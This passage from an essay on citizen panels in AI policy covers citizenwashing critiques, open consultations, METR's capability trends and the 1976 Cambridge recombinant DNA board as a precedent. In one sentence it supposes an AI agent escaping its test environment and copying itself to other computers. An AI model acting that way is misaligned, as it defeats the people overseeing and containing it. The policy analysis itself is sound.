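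### The charge of citizenwashing

Petit and Oleart (2026) think the Belgian panel mainly helped to justify policies the EU had already chosen. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they compare it with the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds (shared digital spaces such as the "metaverse"). They attended every session of both panels, interviewed organisers, talked with members and facilitators, classified the experts by employer, and analysed the recommendations. By "citizenwashing" they mean creating an illusion of public involvement while ruling out any serious use of what people say.

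Their evidence on the virtual worlds panel is strong. The Commission brought together 150 people from across the EU for three weekends and asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". The question left no obvious room to ask whether Europe should develop them. (The American forums on driverless vehicles had included a future without them.) Members were told that the topic had come from an earlier citizens' conference, but Missions Publiques had been lobbying the Commission for a panel on technology. Experts answered the members' first questions only at the end of the opening weekend, when an improvised theatre group also gave comic answers. A Renault director spoke as an expert, and the organisers played the company's promotional video without offering a critical view. One member was still asking what the metaverse was in the final working session.

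The panel produced 23 recommendations, more than a quarter of them on research, innovation, development and the labour market. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and one mentioned penalties for companies. Three months later, the Commission published its strategy on virtual worlds. Petit and Oleart found that the Commission used the recommendations mostly to support its own arguments. The Danish Board of Technology belonged to the consortium that ran the Commission's panels, so experience with the consensus conference does not by itself prevent these outcomes.

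Petit and Oleart make a similar case about the Belgian panel. Negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The 1997 Boston panel had the same bad timing. The organisers gave members no initial briefing, but gave them a list of books and films that included works by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, while trade unions and critical digital rights groups were absent. When a member pointed out that the discussion of AI in war had left out Israel's use of it in Gaza, a moderator cut in and moved on to someone else. Most damagingly, the organisers told the researchers they had changed the speakers for the last weekend because members seemed too negative about AI, which meant they were trying to correct members'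 opinions as well as inform them.

Petit and Oleart are less convincing about what the Belgian panel concluded. They say that its economic ideas mostly concerned attracting private investment, keeping taxes low and forming partnerships with companies, and that it paid little attention to social and environmental effects. But the panel's members called monopolies in AI a danger to democracy, suggested a robot tax, devoted one of their nine messages to the environment and wanted the EU to inspect training data. Much of this fits EU policy, which already favoured regulation, but big technology companies would hardly have written it. Petit and Oleart accept that agreement between a panel and existing policy proves nothing. They could also follow only the French-speaking working groups, although they saw the plenary sessions and found similar arguments in both languages.

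The Belgian organisers had explained some of their choices in 2024, before the critique appeared. They began with what members thought and felt about AI because a formal presentation would have imposed a "framework" on them. They asked for a vision instead of detailed recommendations because technical advice would soon be out of date. Maarten Demarsin, one of the organisers, said in *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) that the panel was not meant to replace legislators, and that it would be "an amazing success" if the findings influenced the EU's strategic agenda or if a later presidency held its own panel.

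It was reasonable to worry that a briefing would frame the discussion, but fifteen demonstrations of working products also frame AI, probably in a flattering way. ECAST handled this better by combining unbriefed focus groups with a properly briefed forum. The choice of a vision is harder to defend, because a government can say it shares a vision without doing anything, whereas it has to accept or reject a specific proposal. The Swiss call for a levy on job losses at least lets people check later whether the levy was introduced.

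None of this shows that panels must end up as public relations. Petit and Oleart say they object only to a version of deliberative democracy that avoids conflict and leaves out unions, parties and campaign groups. The Danish method partly meets that objection by giving stakeholders a role without putting them on the panel.

### Open consultations

Governments more often consult the public about AI by inviting anyone to comment. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied three such consultations and concluded that policymakers were not really listening. They examined how each government sought comments, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad public, who took part, and whether it showed that it had used the comments.

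The American consultation in early 2024 covered AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. It drew 326 comments, 74% of them from individuals. The agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia allowed just over a week for comments on its AI roadmap and received 73, more than half of them from academics. Australia's consultation on responsible AI lasted two months in 2023 and drew 510 submissions. The government also held 11 roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants.

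Aaronson and Moreno rated each government on a scale adapted from one by the International Association for Public Participation, which runs from informing people to letting them decide. They found that all three informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none was responsive. In the clearest case, Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the draft's structure and content intact. The ministry told the researchers it had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the roadmap did not identify any changes. The American agency mentioned the comments in its report but did not show how they had affected it.

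The verdict on Australia seems too harsh. Its government published a response that matched public concerns to planned measures, and it linked the creation of a temporary expert group on AI safeguards to submissions asking for specialised oversight. None of the three citizen panels is known to have received as full a documented reply. Aaronson and Moreno also criticise the governments for hearing from less than 1% of their populations, but a panel of 40 would be a far smaller share. The better criticism is that people who comment are self-selected and get little help understanding the subject. Panels reduce self-selection and largely fix the lack of help, but they do nothing to make a government respond.

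### What members learned and what governments changed

The evidence that members learned is encouraging but limited. Nearly all the American members said at the end that they knew enough to tell someone what AI is and does, but this is their own assessment. Zhang had planned to survey their knowledge before and after, which would be better evidence, but the 2024 article gives no scores.

The Belgian and Swiss organisers measured changes in members' attitudes to AI. The Belgian members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although their own text warned of rising unemployment. The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI, and the change was statistically significant. The Belgian organisers take their figures as a sign that panels transform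 people. That may be true, but the figures don't show whether members became better informed, and overly positive speakers could have produced much the same results. A knowledge test and a comparison group that received the same briefing without deliberating would help separate these explanations.

There is less evidence that policy changed. The Belgian foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, predicted that the panel's vision would inspire the Commission and the Belgian government, but did not name a decision it would affect. The organisers' accounts of the three panels mention no law, budget or regulation that a panel altered. The Belgian and Swiss reports came out too early to record such a change, so its absence from them is not evidence that the panels failed. The Commission still holds panels and has welcomed the recommendations of a recent one on democratic resilience, which shows that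 it finds panels useful but not that they change policy.

An experiment with OpenAI addressed the lack of a reply more directly. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report*, the project asked 1,000 people in June 2023 which risks from AI mattered most to them, and OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. A government could likewise promise to answer a panel by a deadline and give reasons for each proposal it rejects, though it would still be free to reject them all.

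## Should laypeople help decide about advanced AI?

### The argument from expert bias

Sclove argues for lay panels partly because he thinks experts share biases even when they disagree. The OTA sometimes assumed that a group of experts who disagreed would be impartial. According to Sclove, experts on a topic usually want funding for their field and little government interference in it. They tend to be well educated, affluent and well connected, which makes it harder for them to represent everyone else's concerns. They also have a motive, mostly unconscious, to play down ethical questions, because technical knowledge gives them no special authority on ethics and public interest in those questions would weaken their influence. In disputes over nuclear power and hazardous waste, Sclove writes, expert committees often reduced the issue to the probability of measurable harm, while residents also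 cared about fairness and the life of their communities.

The point about money fits AI well, since many leading researchers work for the companies that develop it and often own shares in them. But Sclove expected experts to discourage interference with their research, and some AI experts have themselves asked for some AI research to stop. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded by researchers and technology entrepreneurs, warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". It called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

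Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, explain the letter as a way of setting the agenda, because the pause was meant to give AI labs and experts time to write safety protocols. The people who build the technology would then define both the problem and the solution. This is a fair criticism of who would be in charge, but it does not make the warnings wrong. A panel has more reason to listen to researchers when they say that their own field is dangerous.

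Sclove's point about ethics holds up better. Experts who warn of catastrophe still talk mainly about the probability of harm. The Swiss assembly cared about theatre and scouts, which few such warnings mention, but said little about losing control of AI. Each group passed over something the other thought important, which supports Sclove's proposal to have both expert and lay assessments.

A sceptic could argue that governments can reduce expert bias more simply by hiring people with no financial stake, making them declare their interests and adding some philosophers and sociologists. These measures would reduce financial bias but do little about bias from social position, because philosophers and sociologists are also highly educated and well connected. However, a lay panel may pick up experts' biases too, because it learns most of what it knows about AI from them.

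### Could laypeople understand enough?

The objection that AI is too difficult for laypeople is much stronger for some tasks than for others. If an AI agent escapes from its test environment and starts copying itself to other computers, someone has to read the logs, work out what happened and stop it, probably within hours. Forty residents who meet over two weekends cannot do this, and showing them the details might help someone cause another incident.

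But a panel could help before and after an emergency, on questions where engineers have no special authority. Beforehand, it could consider how much risk society should accept from AI, and for what purpose. It could also say what officials may do in an emergency, such as whether they may shut down a service that hospitals rely on, and for how long. Afterwards, it could judge whether officials had respected those limits.

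Dividing the work this way is difficult because the panel needs to know roughly how large the risk is, and the experts disagree about that. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI developer Anthropic, and says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate as a doubling in the rate of progress, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors) less than a year away, and that if it came so fast it would probably kill everyone. Others draw more modest conclusions from METR's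 work. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that AI models still do poorly on open-ended tasks and said that a fuller understanding would take much more research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A panel would presumably accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in exchange for better medicine and reject a one-in-ten chance. Organisers who supply the probability therefore largely determine the panel's decision. If the panel instead chooses which forecaster to believe, it is doing the technical work it was supposed to leave to others.

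A partial solution is to ask questions that do not need the number. A panel can decide who has to prove that a system is safe or unsafe, how strong the proof must be, and whether it would be worse to hold back a harmless system or release a dangerous one. Technical experts still have to apply the standard, and with evidence this ambiguous they will have a lot of discretion. Different people can therefore set the standard and apply it, but applying it will still involve value judgments, so the panel would need a chance to check how the experts had done so.

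### Would the advice come too late?

METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. Sclove estimated that a lay panel project takes 2 to 12 months. If the trend continues, the time horizon would grow to about 1.5 times its starting length over 2 months and about 10 times over 12. ECAST's projects take at least 18 months, over which it would grow to about 32 times its starting length.

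| Length of project | Growth in task length | Starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 40 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 270 hours |
| 18 months | 32 times | 860 hours |

A year-long project would begin when AI could do tasks that take a person about three and a half working days, and its report would come out when AI could do tasks that take nearly seven working weeks.

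These figures are rough. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, which would mean sevenfold growth in a year instead of tenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of up to 10% in a doubling time of 3.6 months would put growth between 8 and 13 times a year. The horizons are less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

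A tenfold increase in AI's time horizon also doesn't mean that AI becomes ten times as capable or dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress is also slower where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Even so, a panel that worked for a year would have learned about systems far weaker than those in use when it reported.

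How quickly a panel's advice goes out of date depends on what the panel has to decide. Advice on which tasks AI can safely do without supervision would be out of date by the time it was delivered if it relied on the error rates in the briefing. A list of the jobs most at risk would soon be out of date too. But it would still make sense to ask whether someone refused a loan by an AI system may demand a human decision, whether a machine may choose to kill, or who should see the results of safety tests. Liability is somewhere in between. The American assembly of 2023 was more inclined to blame developers and deployers than individual users. That conclusion has lasted because the case for it gets stronger as AI works for longer without a user directing it, but a panel that had concluded the opposite would need to reconsider.

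A standing panel like the one proposed in Edinburgh would help with questions whose answers go out of date. Its members would already know the basics and could spend a weekend on whatever had changed. However, members become less like laypeople the longer they serve, and may grow close to the officials and scientists who brief them. Replacing some members each year would limit both problems, though the new ones would need training. A one-off panel can get part of the same benefit by giving conditional advice, such as recommending a safeguard that takes effect once AI has a specified capability. Neither kind of panel would be fast enough for an emergency.

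### Whom could a panel bind?

A national advisory panel cannot give orders to private developers, at home or abroad. Governments consult expert committees despite the same limit, so it is not a reason to reject lay panels. A panel's advice has force only when a government adopts it. That government can regulate what companies sell in its own market, wherever they are based, but it has little control over what a foreign company develops and uses at home. On those questions, a panel would have to advise the government on what to seek in negotiations with other countries.

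Confidential information is a harder problem. METR had far better access to Anthropic than a group of residents is likely to get, and it could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers speed up. A panel could agree to keep secrets, as juries sometimes do, but then it could not fully explain its conclusions to the public. Alternatively, a trusted evaluator could see the evidence and answer questions the panel chose, but the panel would then depend on the evaluator's judgment.

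Panels could also consider how much secrecy to allow. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on historical precedents for governing AI, treats the American system of nuclear secrecy as a warning. Officials used it to silence critics and cut off legitimate research, and it still failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. The essay accepts that some nuclear secrets needed protecting. Some AI secrets surely need protecting too, but the companies that hold them should not be the only ones to decide which.

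### The citizens who judged recombinant DNA

The American precedent that writers on AI cite most often is the 1976 dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Harvard planned a laboratory there for such work at P3, the second most secure of the four levels set by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Some Harvard biologists thought it unsafe, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings in June and July. After the second hearing, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to experiments that required the two highest levels of security, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

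The City of Cambridge (1976) left the choice of board members to its manager, James Sullivan. He decided against a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists because, he wrote, scientists were the ones having the dispute, and it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He worried that people with an interest in the experiments would control them. Sclove made a similar argument about expert bias 34 years later.

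Sullivan appointed seven to nine residents (accounts differ) from different parts of the city, including a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a social worker. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, says that none had experience of biological research. But not all of them were laypeople in Sclove's sense. One was an infectious disease doctor, and another, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, was aligned with Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who criticised the research.

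The board met twice a week for about four months and ran itself like a jury. Harvard and MIT scientists explained the research they wanted to do, and experts for and against it debated its safety in front of the members. The board could hire consultants, ask for reports from the universities' safety committees and see the laboratory designs.

The board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH's rules and some extra ones. The most important extra rule required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside the laboratory. The board took this safeguard from a University of Michigan study, and wanted it partly because members expected the NIH to let some P4 experiments move to P3 laboratories later. In *DNA, Eventually*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, Dalton quotes praise for the board from eminent scientists on both sides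 of the dispute. George Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson thought the rule on bacteria was stricter than necessary but had no other reservation.

The board believed that its membership had made a difference. According to Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, its report said that worries about universities losing money or researchers were "never an issue in the deliberations". The report also put the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside the board's remit, which covered only public health. The board therefore spent its time on a disputed technical risk, which people who raise the competence objection would keep from laypeople, and handled it well enough to satisfy scientists on both sides. However, it had months to deliberate, a narrow question and experts who argued in front of it.

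The council adopted the recommendations on 7 February 1977 by 9 votes to 0, after rejecting Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff and to include a technician and an outside member of the community on their safety committees. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The ordinance also created a permanent city committee, which still exists, to inspect laboratories and recommend changes to the rules as federal guidelines developed. McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* that the council had recalled the review board after three dormant years to consider commercial production.

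The rules did not drive the industry away. Some 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, and about 90 communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules by 2024. Scheffler argues that young companies valued local regulation because it protected them and their investors from sudden public opposition. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), a workshop report on another hazardous kind of biology, likewise attributes Biogen's choice of Cambridge to the city's clear and consistent rules. The presence of Harvard and MIT must also have mattered a great deal, so we can conclude only that strict rules were compatible with growth, though they may have helped it.

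### Cambridge and Asilomar as precedents for AI

Cambridge acted a year after scientists had tried to settle the matter themselves. In February 1975 about 140 of them, mostly molecular biologists, met with a few lawyers and journalists at Asilomar in California. They had already voluntarily paused some experiments, and they agreed on safeguards for resuming them, which became the basis of the NIH's rules. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute deliberately chose the same place for an invitation-only conference that produced 23 voluntary principles for AI.

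Critics of Asilomar say that scientists decided which questions mattered. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy, made this case in a 2025 session on AI. She said Asilomar addressed risks to workers and the environment but neglected ethics, the concentration of farming in fewer hands, and private control of what had been public (Ford School of Public Policy, *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy*, 2025). In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) thinks Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves.

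Some people who want AI regulated still defend Asilomar. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits it with decades of research without one documented public health incident. That record can't show whether citizens should have been involved, because it covers research in places both with and without lay boards.

Several writers prefer Cambridge as the model for AI. Issues in Science and Technology describes Asilomar as a small part of a much longer negotiation and concludes that self-policing is not enough. MIT STS's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026) reports that Gorman, director of the MIT Museum, calls Cambridge a "forgotten blueprint" for governing AI. In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, the historian Luis Campos makes the weaker claim that people weigh the prospects and risks of new technologies in familiar ways even when the technologies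 differ.

The contrast with Asilomar is easy to exaggerate. Cambridge started with the scientists' safeguards and added to them. Its board also didn't consider the issues that Parthasarathy says Asilomar missed, because the city had asked only about public health. A lay panel on AI that was given an equally narrow question would probably miss the same issues.

Cambridge also had advantages that no panel on AI has had. The research stopped while the board deliberated. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the total delay at seven months, and METR's trend implies that the length of task AI can complete would nearly quadruple in that time. Unless developers everywhere paused, a panel on AI would have to judge technology that kept changing while it deliberated. Citizen panels on AI have also mostly had to look for someone to listen, whereas the Cambridge board advised a council that was waiting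 for its answer and was ready to ban the research.

Recombinant DNA and AI also differ in who is at risk. Gorman concedes that recombinant DNA was "a contained problem in a handful of laboratories", while AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms. A leak from Harvard would have threatened the neighbours first, so the city had a clear reason to act, and its public health powers gave it the legal means. The city's rules eventually bound private companies that the federal guidelines did not cover, and the state's highest court upheld its authority to make them. But an AI model trained on one continent can harm people on another, and their own city or country may have no control over the training.

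Even Cambridge could make rules only within its city limits. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who steered the board's proposals through, told colleagues that the city could not stop the research. If scientists couldn't work in their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", the next town. Many nearby towns later wrote their own rules, but that took years, and they were dealing with companies that needed buildings, drains and permits from them.
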